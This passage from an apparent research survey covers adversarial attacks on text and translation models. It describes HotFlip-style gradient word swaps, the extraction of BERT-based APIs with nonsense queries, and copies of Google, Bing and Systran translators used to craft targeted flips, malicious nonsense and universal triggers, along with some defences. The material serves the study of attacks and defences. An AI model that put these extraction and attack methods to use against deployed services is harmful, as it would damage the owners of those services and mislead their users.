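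Defenders can train a classifier on shifted word vectors even though, as *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes, these typically match no word in the dictionary. The training still works because the vectors never leave the model, but the shifts are hard to interpret. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) made them easier to interpret by allowing only shifts that point from one word towards other real words. An attacker, however, needs an actual sentence to send to the victim model.

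Another way to turn a word into numbers is a one-hot vector, which has one position for every word in the dictionary, with a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. Adding 0.1 to some positions gives a blend of several words, which can't be written as text. Zhang and colleagues report that image-style gradient attacks on such vectors produce invalid characters or word sequences.

### Moving to the nearest real word

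One workaround is to compute the shift anyway and then pick a real word whose vector is close to the result. In an invented example, a substitute labels the review "a good film" positive. Each word vector has two numbers, and the gradient of the substitute's loss at "good" is $g = (-2.0, 0.5)$, so the loss rises when the first number falls or the second rises.

| Word | Vector | Difference from "good" | Difference · $g$ |
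|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.6, 0.2) | | |
| decent | (0.5, 0.3) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.25 |
| fine | (0.2, 0.1) | (−0.4, −0.1) | 0.75 |
| bad | (−0.7, 0.1) | (−1.3, −0.1) | 2.55 |

A sign step of 0.3 from "good" leads to (0.3, 0.5), where there is no word. The nearest word is "decent", 0.28 away, so the attacker writes "a decent film". *TextBugger* (2018), which introduced a different attack, used a method of this kind as a baseline. The baseline applied the sign step to the vectors of the whole text and then searched for the nearest real words. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises the method for replacing all the words with their neighbours, which produces "word-salad outputs".

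Papernot and McDaniel's group had already tried a more selective version in 2016. Their victim was a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward from word to word. The usual way of computing gradients does not work through the loop this memory forms, so they unfolded the network into a chain with one copy per word. Then they changed one word at a time until the label flipped. To replace a word, they found the direction that lowers the score of the predicted class and chose the dictionary word whose difference from the original best matched the signs of that direction. In the example above, the move to "decent" goes down and then up, which matches the signs of $g$ exactly, so this rule also picks "decent".

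The attack caused errors on all 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words. The classifier had labelled all of these reviews correctly in training but only 78 percent of the separate test reviews. The attack therefore succeeded on texts that the model had largely memorised, and the paper gives no figure for new ones. The rule also did not check meaning or grammar, and because it compared only signs, a distant word could score as well as a close one. It changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

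In a second experiment, the inputs were sequences of ordinary numbers, which the researchers could change directly. They concluded that moving from images to language had introduced a new difficulty in how models prepare their inputs. Their attacker could see all of the model's weights, and they wrote that adapting the substitute attack to recurrent networks would take more research.

### HotFlip: scoring every swap at once

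Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, approached the problem from the other side. They started from the changes that a writer can actually make, such as swapping one character or word for another, and used the gradient to estimate how much each would raise the loss. In one-hot form, swapping word $a$ for word $b$ at position $i$ means subtracting 1 at $a$'s place and adding 1 at $b$'s. The estimated rise in the loss $J$ is therefore a difference between two entries of the gradient:

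$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two word vectors, and $g$ is the gradient at position $i$, as in the table. For "fine", the dot product is $(-0.4)(-2.0) + (-0.1)(0.5) = 0.75$. The estimate for "decent", which the sign-based methods above would have picked, is 0.25, a third as large.

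The attacker gets all these estimates by running the model forwards once and backwards once. Testing every swap directly would take about 200,000 runs for a 20-word review and a 10,000-word dictionary. The estimates are only first-order, though. They assume that the loss changes in a straight line between the two words, which is doubtful for a jump as large as the one from "good" to "bad". To change several words, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising partly altered texts and computes new gradients after each change.

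Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a character-level news classifier. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the classifier's label from world news, at 57 percent confidence, to science and technology, at 95 percent. The attack could change up to 10 percent of a text's characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of texts, even counting only errors made with at least 90 percent confidence. The typos had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49 to 85.71 percent.

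The word-level version was much weaker. The formula ranks "bad" as the best replacement for "good", but that swap makes the review negative. To prevent this, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to be the same part of speech and their vectors to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they could make only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2 percent of the film-review sentences that their classifier had labelled correctly. *OutFlip* (2021), which builds on HotFlip, describes the whole-word swap with the same similarity and part-of-speech tests.

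### Early transfer tables

The first transfer results for word swaps came largely from side experiments in papers about direct attacks. Researchers altered texts until one model failed, then gave the same texts to another. The models were built for the same public dataset, so these experiments did not address how an attacker would get data. Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler for film reviews and for natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) did the same in *BERT-ATTACK*, using replacement words that BERT predicted would fit in each position.

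The table gives the second model's accuracy on the altered texts, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

| Attack | Reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | IMDB: 74.9–90.2% | SNLI: 49.4–67.7% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB: 71–87% | MNLI: 43–60% |
| PDBS | Yelp: 52.5–56.7% | MNLI: 65.1–72.6% |

In the first two rows, altered texts transfer much better in inference than in review classification. The third row shows the opposite pattern. It comes from *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), whose attack, PDBS, searches more widely for swaps. The paper nevertheless describes the result as consistent with TextFooler's. The rows differ in datasets, models and attacks, so the type of task alone probably does not determine how well swaps transfer.

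Some of the apparent transfer in inference may also not be real. The sentences are very short (those TextFooler altered averaged eight words), so a single swap can change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid running, from which "a kid is running" follows but "a girl is running" does not. If a swap like this makes two models change their answers, both are right, but the table counts it as a successful transfer. Human judges in the BERT-Attack study gave the original label to 90 percent of the unaltered inference pairs but only 70 percent of the altered ones. For film reviews, the figures were 91 and 85 percent.

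### Copying a model with nonsense

The attacker still needed training data for the substitute. In work on images, attackers had generated queries by searching for inputs near the victim's class boundaries. Krishna, Tomar, Papernot and colleagues (2019) tried the equivalent on text in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, using HotFlip to guide their choice of queries. They mention the attempt only in a footnote, reporting "limited success" without figures, so it is hard to know how badly it did or why.

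The attacker then tried a much simpler method, querying the victim with text unrelated to its task. The victim was BERT-large, a 24-layer model that had learned general patterns of English by predicting hidden words in a large body of text. Its owner had then fine-tuned it, training it further on labelled examples of one task. The attacker started from the same public release of BERT and fine-tuned it on the victim's answers.

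The researchers compared two ways of generating queries, both based on WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles:

- The random-word generator picks a length from the collection's sentence lengths. For classification tasks, it then draws that many words at random from the 10,000 most common. One result began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the victim labelled it negative with 77 percent confidence.
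- The Wikipedia generator takes a real sentence and replaces any word outside the 10,000 most common with a random common one. One result was "So many were produced that thousands were Brown's by coin 1973", which the victim labelled positive with 99 percent confidence.

This was enough for sentiment, but tasks with two-part inputs needed an extra rule. For MNLI, a large inference dataset, the researchers made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three of its words at random. They chose this rule after testing others. With two unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the victim almost always answered "neutral" or "contradiction", and the substitute model scored 52.0 percent. When the second sentence was a shuffled version of the first, the victim generally answered "entailment", and the substitute scored 56.1 percent. Replacing three words gave a better mix of answers and a score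 of 76.0 percent, which rose to 77.8 percent when they also replaced rare words.

For SQuAD, where a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph, the random paragraphs used words in proportion to their frequency in Wikipedia. Each question was 5 to 15 words drawn from the paragraph, with a word such as "what" or "where" in front and a question mark at the end. Without the opening word and question mark, the copy trained on random words scored 71.0 instead of 79.1. These rules partly replace the Jacobian used for images, since they steer queries towards inputs on which the victim's answers vary. They require knowing the task's format but no real examples of the task.

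### How good the copies were

In the main experiment, the attacker sent as many queries as there were examples in the victim's training set. All scores are on the task's real test questions. For SQuAD, the score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Random-word copy | Wikipedia copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
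| SST2 (film-review sentences) | 67,349 | $62.35 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI (inference) | 392,702 | $387.82 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD (questions on a paragraph) | 87,599 | $115.01 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,427 | $5.42 | 76.1% | failed to train | 66.8% |

The sentiment copy, trained on random words instead of real reviews, came within three points of the victim's score. The copies did worse on tasks with two-part inputs. The BoolQ result is weak because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1 percent. With 50 times as many queries, at an estimated cost of $516, the BoolQ copy reached 72.7 percent.

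The costs are based on Google's prices for sentiment and entity analysis, because Google sold no service for the other three tasks. Krishna and colleagues warn that actual costs could be lower, because some services offer a number of free queries and an attacker could open several accounts. Other services are free to use through a website, which an attacker could query automatically.

The victim returned full probabilities in these tests, but training the copied model on only the hard labels for the Wikipedia queries lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 91.4 to 91.3 percent on SST2, from 77.8 to 77.1 on MNLI, and from 66.8 to 66.0 on BoolQ. Hiding scores therefore gives a company little protection against copying, although it does make direct attacks like TextFooler harder.

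They also varied the number of queries, from a tenth of the victim's training set (0.1x) to ten times its size (10x).

| Task and queries | 0.1x | 0.2x | 0.5x | 1x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, random words | 75.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| SST2, Wikipedia | 89.6% | 90.6% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| MNLI, random words | 59.1% | 70.6% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| MNLI, Wikipedia | 68.0% | 71.6% | 75.9% | 77.8% | 79.3% |

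On SST2, the copy trained on random words gained 14 points of accuracy between 0.1x and 1x and nothing after that. The copy trained on Wikipedia text was already close to its best at 0.1x, about 6,700 queries. A model trained on the same number of real labelled reviews scored 90.4 percent, less than a point above the Wikipedia copy. So the type of text matters most when queries are few. On MNLI, neither copy came within six points of the victim even at 10x, nearly four million queries, which suggests the remaining gap came from the type of text rather than the amount. On SQuAD, by contrast, the random-word copy kept improving, from 79.1 at 1x to 85.8 at 10x.

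### What the pretrained model contributed

Random inputs had failed when Papernot and colleagues tried them on images, and the main reason they worked here seems to be pretraining. The image substitutes learned everything from their queries, whereas BERT already knew a great deal about English and only had to learn the task. (Random noise does not always fail on images. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2019 study that copied an MNIST classifier with it.)

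To test this, they trained QANet, a question-answering model with no such pretraining, on the victim's answers. It scored 79.5 with real SQuAD questions, so it could learn the task. It scored 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words, compared with 86.1 and 79.1 for BERT. Without its ready-made word vectors, QANet's scores fell to 54.0 and 43.2.

The attacker's model did not have to match the victim's. The next experiment paired BERT-large with BERT-base, which has half as many layers, and used Wikipedia text as queries.

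| Victim | Attacker's model | Copy's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% |

For either victim, the larger model made a better copy. XLNet-large, a different pretrained model, scored 89.2 on SQuAD to BERT-large's 86.1 with the same queries and answers, but it also scored higher when trained on real data, by 92.8 to 90.6. The researchers concluded that an attacker should start from the most powerful model available, and that matching the victim's architecture matters less. That conclusion is about accuracy, which on images turned out to be a poor guide to whether attacks transfer.

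### Why the copies diverge on unfamiliar text

On the original test questions, the copies' agreement with their victims was about equal to their accuracy or slightly higher. On SST2, agreement was 92.8 percent for the copy trained on random words and 94.9 percent for the one trained on Wikipedia text. On MNLI, the figures were 80.4 and 82.2 percent. But agreement fell sharply on new queries generated the same way as the copies' training data. The SQuAD copy trained on Wikipedia text had an F1 agreement of 86.6 with the victim on real questions, but only 59.2 on new Wikipedia queries. For the copy trained on random words, F1 agreement fell from 78.1 to 50.5.

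A victim model's answers to nonsense are partly accidental. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims on the same data, changing only the random starting point. All five had almost the same accuracy, but their agreement with one another was 90.4 on real test questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. When a question has no defined correct answer, training does not settle which answer a model gives, so a copy has no general rule to learn from those answers.

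Nonsense queries on which the five victims agreed produced clearly better copies than the same number of nonsense queries chosen at random. An attacker cannot sort queries this way because that requires several versions of the victim, but the researchers suggest that agreement among several copies might work instead. These queries still made little sense to people. On Wikipedia questions where all five victims gave the same answer, human readers gave that answer 23 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for real SQuAD questions.

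This study measured how well a model can be copied. It mentions adversarial examples as one possible use of a stolen model, but did not test whether texts altered to fool the copy also fool the victim. Its agreement results give reasons to expect either success or failure. A film review with three words swapped is still close to the reviews on which copy and victim agree, but the attacker chose those swaps to push it towards unusual inputs, where agreement is low. Researchers began testing attacks built on extracted text classifiers in the following two years.

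A victim model can also detect nonsense queries. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished real MNLI inputs from Wikipedia queries with 99.3 percent accuracy. It did almost as well on random words, which it had not trained on. They also tested a SQuAD victim that could return "no answer", which it did for 97.2 percent of the random-word queries and 78.6 percent of the Wikipedia ones. The copy made with random-word queries scored 48.8 and the copy made with Wikipedia queries scored 64.3, compared with 80.4 for the victim. The researchers point out that an attacker could discard most of the queries that got no answer.

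### Choosing better text

Queries that resemble the victim's data are harder to detect and more useful for training the substitute. Few random Wikipedia sentences are relevant to the task. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) found in *MeaeQ* that sending such sentences to a hate-speech detector could produce a ratio of 30 to 1 between the two labels. At that ratio, a few hundred queries yield only a handful of examples of the rarer class.

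MeaeQ chooses its queries in two steps. First, it uses a ready-made inference model to estimate the probability that a statement such as "This is a movie review" follows from each sentence in WikiText-103, and keeps the sentences that score at least 0.95. Second, it groups these into as many clusters as the attacker has queries and sends the victim the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster, which avoids sending several near-duplicates. The victim returns hard labels, and the attacker needs to know only what the service is for.

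The table compares MeaeQ with two alternatives by the copy's agreement with the victim. One alternative picks Wikipedia sentences at random. The other works in rounds, each time sending the sentences for which the current copy's predictions are least certain. The victim and copy were both BERT-base, and each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Victim's task | Queries | Random Wikipedia | Least certain | MeaeQ |
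|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| SST2 film reviews | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| AG News topics | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

The first random figure was 45.2 percent in all ten runs, probably because the copy gave every text the same label. MeaeQ's advantage is largest on hate speech and IMDB. On news it is small and within the variation between runs, which Dai and colleagues attribute to Wikipedia articles already resembling news. The "least certain" method usually beats random choice once it has a few hundred queries, so a substitute can help guide queries on text. It chooses among existing sentences, which avoids the difficulty of building new ones from a gradient.

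The source of the text made more difference than how the attacker chose from it. Against the IMDB victim, 320 queries picked at random gave 63.2 percent agreement when they came from Wikipedia, 76.5 percent when they came from SST2, a different set of film reviews, and 84.7 percent when they came from the victim's own training texts. MeaeQ reached 79.9 percent with text from Wikipedia, which was better than random SST2 reviews but about five points below random picks from the victim's data. Dai and colleagues also found that random words did not work well. That fits the earlier SST2 curve, in which random words were already far behind Wikipedia at 6,700 queries.

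They also copied a hate-speech detector built from ChatGPT and written instructions. After about 1,530 queries, their best copy agreed with it on 85.4 percent of test texts, compared with 59.8 percent for the same model trained on random Wikipedia sentences. These figures are the best of ten runs, not averages, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

Later extraction work has concentrated on chat models, which write whole replies instead of choosing a label. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists queries that attackers have used, including random words, Wikipedia text, SQuAD-style prompts, task-relevant selections and questions about specialised subjects. Each query may look plausible by itself, so the paper proposes looking for signs of extraction across a window of a customer's requests.

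There are now so many methods that it is hard to tell which gains come from better queries. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack may look stronger only because it was tested with a different model, dataset or number of queries. They compared six methods on the same victim, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and started each copy from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Four methods draw queries from a shared pool of twelve public datasets, a fifth wraps queries from that pool in prompt templates, and the sixth expands a few seed queries with templates and follow-up questions. Most comparisons used 1,000 queries, and a separate test of four methods used 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The ranking of the methods changed with the measure, such as how well the copy did the tasks or how closely it matched the victim. The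 study did not measure how well adversarial examples transferred from the copy to the victim.

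## 2020: Copying commercial translation systems and attacking them

Krishna and colleagues had shown that an attacker can copy a text model through its answers, but they did not test whether text altered to fool the copy also fools the original. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, tested this on live commercial services. They sent ordinary English sentences to the translation systems of Google, Bing and Systran and trained a copy of each system on its German translations. They then used gradients to craft inputs that attacked the copies, and entered those inputs into the real services. The attacks worked as of April 2020, but the researchers reported them to all three companies, so the same inputs may well fail today.

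Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could deliberately find harmful translation errors. They cite an accidental one, in which Facebook's software translated a user's Arabic post meaning "good morning" as "attack them", leading to the user's arrest.

The services return translations without probabilities, so the attacker gets the equivalent of a hard label. But a translated sentence contains many word choices, so each query provides more information for training the copy than a single class label would.

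### Scoring a translation

A sentence has many correct translations, so researchers cannot simply count right and wrong answers. The usual score, BLEU, compares a translation with a reference, normally written by a human, and counts the runs of one to four words that they share:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot b \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The factor $b$ is less than 1 if the translation is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. In this invented example, the reference is "he was born in New York City in 1946".

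| Translation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | $b$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he was born in New York in 1946 | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 0.88 | 68 |
| he was born in New York City in 1964 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 86 |

The translation with the wrong year scores higher than the accurate one because BLEU measures wording, not meaning. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set. Good systems often score only around 30, since a correct translation may share few long runs of words with the reference.

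### Trial copies

Before querying the services, Wallace and colleagues trained their own German-to-English victim model on TED talks and copied it under different conditions. The last column below is a BLEU score that uses the victim's output as the reference, and it is the translation counterpart of agreement.

| Copy | BLEU on TED talks | BLEU against the victim's output |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, same sentences | 34.4 | 69.7 |
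| Different architecture | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Different sentences, three times as many | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Different architecture and sentences | 33.8 | 63.2 |

The victim scored 34.6. Two models trained on the same human translations and differing only in their random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. So even the copy with the least in common with the victim resembled it slightly more than a second model trained on the victim's own data did.

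The "different sentences" came from proceedings of the European Parliament, which are quite unlike TED talks. Using them slowed the copying but did not prevent it. When the attacker used the same source sentences as the victim, the copy learned faster than the victim had learned from human translations. The researchers think this is because machine translations are simpler than human ones. All their queries were well-formed sentences, unlike the random-word queries used to copy BERT.

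### Copying the three services

For the real services, they used the roughly 4.5 million sentences in the English half of WMT14, a public English–German collection. To check that the services had not trained on this collection, they compared the services' scores on its training and test portions and found them about equal. Each copy was a large Transformer, the standard architecture for translation at the time.

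| Test | System | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News | Copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| TED talks | Service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| TED talks | Copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the services on news and within 0.9 on TED talks. Their news translations scored between 65.6 and 69.0 BLEU against the services' own output, about the same as the trial copies had scored against their victim.

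The researchers also copied Google's Nepali-to-English system, using about 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia and two million from a web crawl. Google's system scored 22.1, the copy 22.0, and the best public system 15.1. For a language with little public training data, copying the service gave the attacker a much better translator than they could have downloaded.

Translating the 4.5 million English sentences would have cost $12,803 at Google's prices, or $6,000 through a Bing subscription. The researchers estimated that an attacker could instead collect the translations from a service's free website for about $10 in rented computing. This would take 6,207 machine-hours at five seconds per sentence, or about 259 days on one machine, so the attacker would need to run many at once. None of these estimates includes the cost of training the copy.

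### Four attacks on the copies

The attack is a version of HotFlip's first-order token swap. It runs the 50 replacements ranked highest by the gradient through the copy and keeps the one that works best, rather than simply using the top-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues found that trying at least ten replacements was critical.

They used this search for four purposes:

- A targeted flip changes a few words of the input so that a chosen word in the translation becomes a different chosen word. When "100°F" became "102°F" in a call for help, Google's German version gave the temperature as 22°C.
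- Malicious nonsense is gibberish that the system translates as a fluent, offensive or threatening sentence. The search starts from the sentence itself and garbles it as far as it can without changing the copy's translation.
- A universal trigger is a short string that makes the translation wrong when someone adds it to almost any input.
- A suffix dropper is a string that makes the system leave out both the string and everything after it.

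Targeted flips and malicious nonsense require a new search for each sentence. For the other two attacks, the attacker averages the gradient over a batch of sentences and looks for one string that works on all of them.

### How often the attacks transferred

The researchers tested targeted flips and malicious nonsense on 200 news sentences. For flips, they picked a word in the translation that had an antonym and tried to make the system produce the antonym instead. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

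| Attack | Service | Worked on the copy | Transfer rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Targeted flip | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Targeted flip | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Malicious nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Malicious nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Malicious nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

For targeted flips on Google, the attack worked on the copy for 175 of the 200 sentences (87.5 percent), and the published transfer rate is 22 percent. If that rate is a share of the 175, the attack transferred for about 19 percent of all the sentences. But 22.0 percent of 175 is 38.5, which is not a whole number, and all six transfer rates are multiples of half a percent, as shares of 200 always are. The published rates may therefore already be shares of all 200 sentences, in which case the overall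 rate for this row is 22 percent.

These rates are low compared with those for images, but the attack had to cause one particular mistake, whereas an attack on a classifier usually succeeds with any wrong label. However, Wallace and colleagues describe no check that the altered sentence kept its meaning, and only barred the attack from inserting the translation of the target word or its synonyms. Flips changed 10 to 13 percent of the input's tokens (words or pieces of words).

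The malicious nonsense figures come from the same news sentences, so they measure how far someone can garble ordinary text before the translation changes. On the copies, the attack changed 29 to 37 percent of the tokens. The attack reverses the usual adversarial example, because the system produces a clear translation of text that is meaningless to a human reader.

The universal strings worked much better, although the researchers tried each on only one service because they had to check the results by hand. With the trigger added, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its original ones, meaning they shared almost no wording. Adding the same number of random tokens instead gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8 in two trials. The suffix dropper worked on Bing for 76 of 100 inputs, which combined ten openings with ten endings. An attacker needs only one universal string that transfers, and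 the paper doesn't report how many the researchers tried before finding these.

### What the queries added

To find out how many of these attacks might have worked without a copy, Wallace and colleagues trained another large Transformer on WMT14 with its human translations. They sent Google nothing while building the attacks. Attacks on this model transferred to Google 8.8 percent of the time, which they describe as about half as often as attacks on the copy.

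This is a good control because the two models had the same kind of architecture and were trained on the same English sentences. Only the German differed, so the gain probably came from Google's translations. The size of the gain is less certain because the paper doesn't state which attack produced the 8.8 percent. That figure is about half of the 17.5 percent for malicious nonsense, but only two fifths of the 22 percent for targeted flips. The researchers also ran the control only against Google.

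### A defence that changes the answers

A classifier's owner might defend it against copying by hiding or blurring its probabilities, but a translation service doesn't return any. Wallace and colleagues had the victim system sometimes return a different translation, chosen to mislead any copy trained on it. One alternative to "other places in the country had similar rooms" was "other sites in the country had similar rooms".

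For each input, the victim produces its normal translation $y$ and 100 alternatives. It discards those whose BLEU score against $y$ falls below a threshold, so that the answer stays close to the original. It then estimates the gradient $g$ that a copy would follow if it trained on each translation, and picks the alternative $\tilde{y}$ whose gradient points furthest from that of $y$:

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_{y'} \; \arccos \frac{g(y') \cdot g(y)}{\|g(y')\|\,\|g(y)\|}$$

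The victim has no access to the attacker's copy, so it computes the gradients on ten saved versions of a model of its own. If no alternative passes the threshold, or the angle is too small to matter, the victim returns $y$. This happened for 62 to 73 percent of inputs, depending on the threshold.

The test used the trial victim from the TED experiments and a copy of it with the same architecture, trained on the same source sentences. The malicious nonsense was built from 400 sentences.

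| Lowest BLEU allowed | Copy's BLEU against the victim's output | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

The defence lowered the quality of both models, but it lowered the copy's more. In one setting the victim's BLEU fell from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The victim also has to generate and compare 100 extra translations per request, which would take a lot of computation for a busy service.

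A defence of this kind can't be expected to bring transfer down to zero, because attacks transferred 11.5 percent of the time even between two models that the researchers trained on separate halves of the TED data. If that rate is the floor, copying added 26.5 percentage points to it, and the defence's strictest setting removed 11 of those points, or about 40 percent. The researchers did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and they could not test it on the commercial services.

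### Later attacks use ready-made translators

Most later attacks did not copy the target system. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) used Marian, a family of translation models that anyone can download, as the substitute. It adapts the nearest-word method previously tried on classifiers, measuring nearness with a language model's vectors and penalising sentences to which that model assigns low probability. The attack leaves most tokens unchanged.

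An attack counted as successful if it cut the translation's BLEU score to less than half its original value. TransFool succeeded 67.8 percent of the time on Google's English-to-French service and 67.4 percent of the time on its English-to-German service, although the substitute translated into French.

Both figures are more than three times the best overall rate in the 2020 study, but the task is easier. Any large change in wording counts as a success, and the attack checks its progress on the victim until a sentence works. This took 23 to 36 queries per sentence on mBART50, an open model that was also a victim, and the paper gives no count for Google. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) allows even more tries. It runs the gradient search on Marian, then samples 100 altered sentences and tests them on mBART50. Its success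 was almost the same as when it attacked a model directly.

The BLEU criterion also counts some accurate translations as failures. In one TransFool example, "The most eager is Oregon" became "The most eager is Quebec". The French translation left out "the most eager" but correctly said "Québec", which lowered its score because the reference was still about Oregon. To separate translation errors from correct translations of altered words, Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated sentences into French and back and scored how well the meaning survived. The score was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the altered ones. The attack made the translator worse, but by less than the BLEU figures suggest.

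The problem is clearer with an older attack in the same paper, which replaces words with their neighbours in the translator's vector space and produces sentences such as "Theve eager is Oregon, C aren enlisting 5,000 drivers". It succeeded on 36.5 percent of sentences against Marian, the system used to build it, and 37.2 percent against Google. Garbled input is likely to produce a garbled translation on any system, so the nearly equal rates are weak evidence that the two systems share weaknesses.

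The same pattern appears with language models used as translators. In *Vision-fused Attack*, Xue, Hao and colleagues (2024) replaced Chinese characters with similar-looking ones, using Marian as the substitute model, and sent the altered text to several chat models. They compared this attack with earlier ones, again counting an attack as successful if it halved the BLEU score. The results below are for Chinese-to-English news.

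| Attack | Marian (substitute) | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3.5 | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-fused | 38.2% | 38.5% | 28.1% | 22.3% |
| Seq2Sick | 19.8% | 27.3% | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| DRTT | 17.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% | 18.7% |

The two older attacks did better against LLaMA and GPT-3.5 than against Marian, the model they were built on. An attack that relied on Marian's particular errors should do worse against other models, so these attacks probably changed what the sentences meant, and even a good translation no longer matched the reference. A study by Xue and colleagues supports this. Its 105 readers rated DRTT's sentences the easiest to understand but less faithful to the originals than those of the vision-fused attack. The vision-fused attack did about ten points worse against GPT-3.5 than against Marian, which looks more like ordinary transfer.

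*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) aims instead to change the class that a classifier assigns to the translation. In one example, the model translated an altered sentence about a film into its exact opposite. The paper reports moderate transfer between translation models. The sentences that most damaged the first model's translation also transferred best.

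Success rates also depend on the test sentences. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, repeated the TransFool attack on Google's English-to-French service with sentences from a different collection. BLEU fell by 21 percent on average, compared with 55 percent in the original TransFool paper. Google may also have changed its system between the two tests.

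Wang and colleagues proposed TDOA, an attack that uses a small classifier as its substitute instead of a translator. The attacker runs 50 texts through the victim, sorts the texts and outputs into three clusters by similarity, and trains the classifier to predict the cluster. The attack then swaps in synonyms that push a text towards the most distant cluster. The table compares TDOA on Google with TransFool and PROTES. PROTES, from *Translate your gibberish* (Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2023), uses no substitute and searches for adversarial texts by querying the victim directly.

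| Attack | Queries per sentence, French | Fall in BLEU, French | Queries per sentence, Chinese | Fall in BLEU, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTES | 45.7 | 20% | 57.2 | 38% |
| TransFool | 18.2 | 21% | 11.5 | 41% |
| TDOA, one try | 1 | 23% | 1 | 41% |
| TDOA, five tries | 5 | 27% | 5 | 47% |

Apart from 50 queries for training, TDOA used one query per sentence and did about as much damage as attacks that needed many more queries. The small classifier's success suggests that an attacker can lower BLEU without closely imitating the victim. Lowering BLEU is a weaker result than the targeted flips of 2020, which had to produce a particular wrong word.

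The drops in BLEU for French are also modest. This fits *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which compared several attacks and found modern translation models only slightly vulnerable, and less vulnerable than image models and text classifiers. Character-level changes did the most damage, possibly because they produce text unlike the training data.

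## 2020–2021: Giving the attacker more data

Two groups measured whether extra data made adversarial examples transfer better, one on image classifiers and one on text classifiers. Krishna and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues, working around the same time, did not measure this.

### The substitute attack with real training data

Papernot and colleagues had started their attack with 100 to 1,000 images. In *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker the victim's entire training set and unlimited queries, to test a defence against the strongest attacker who could not see the victim's weights.

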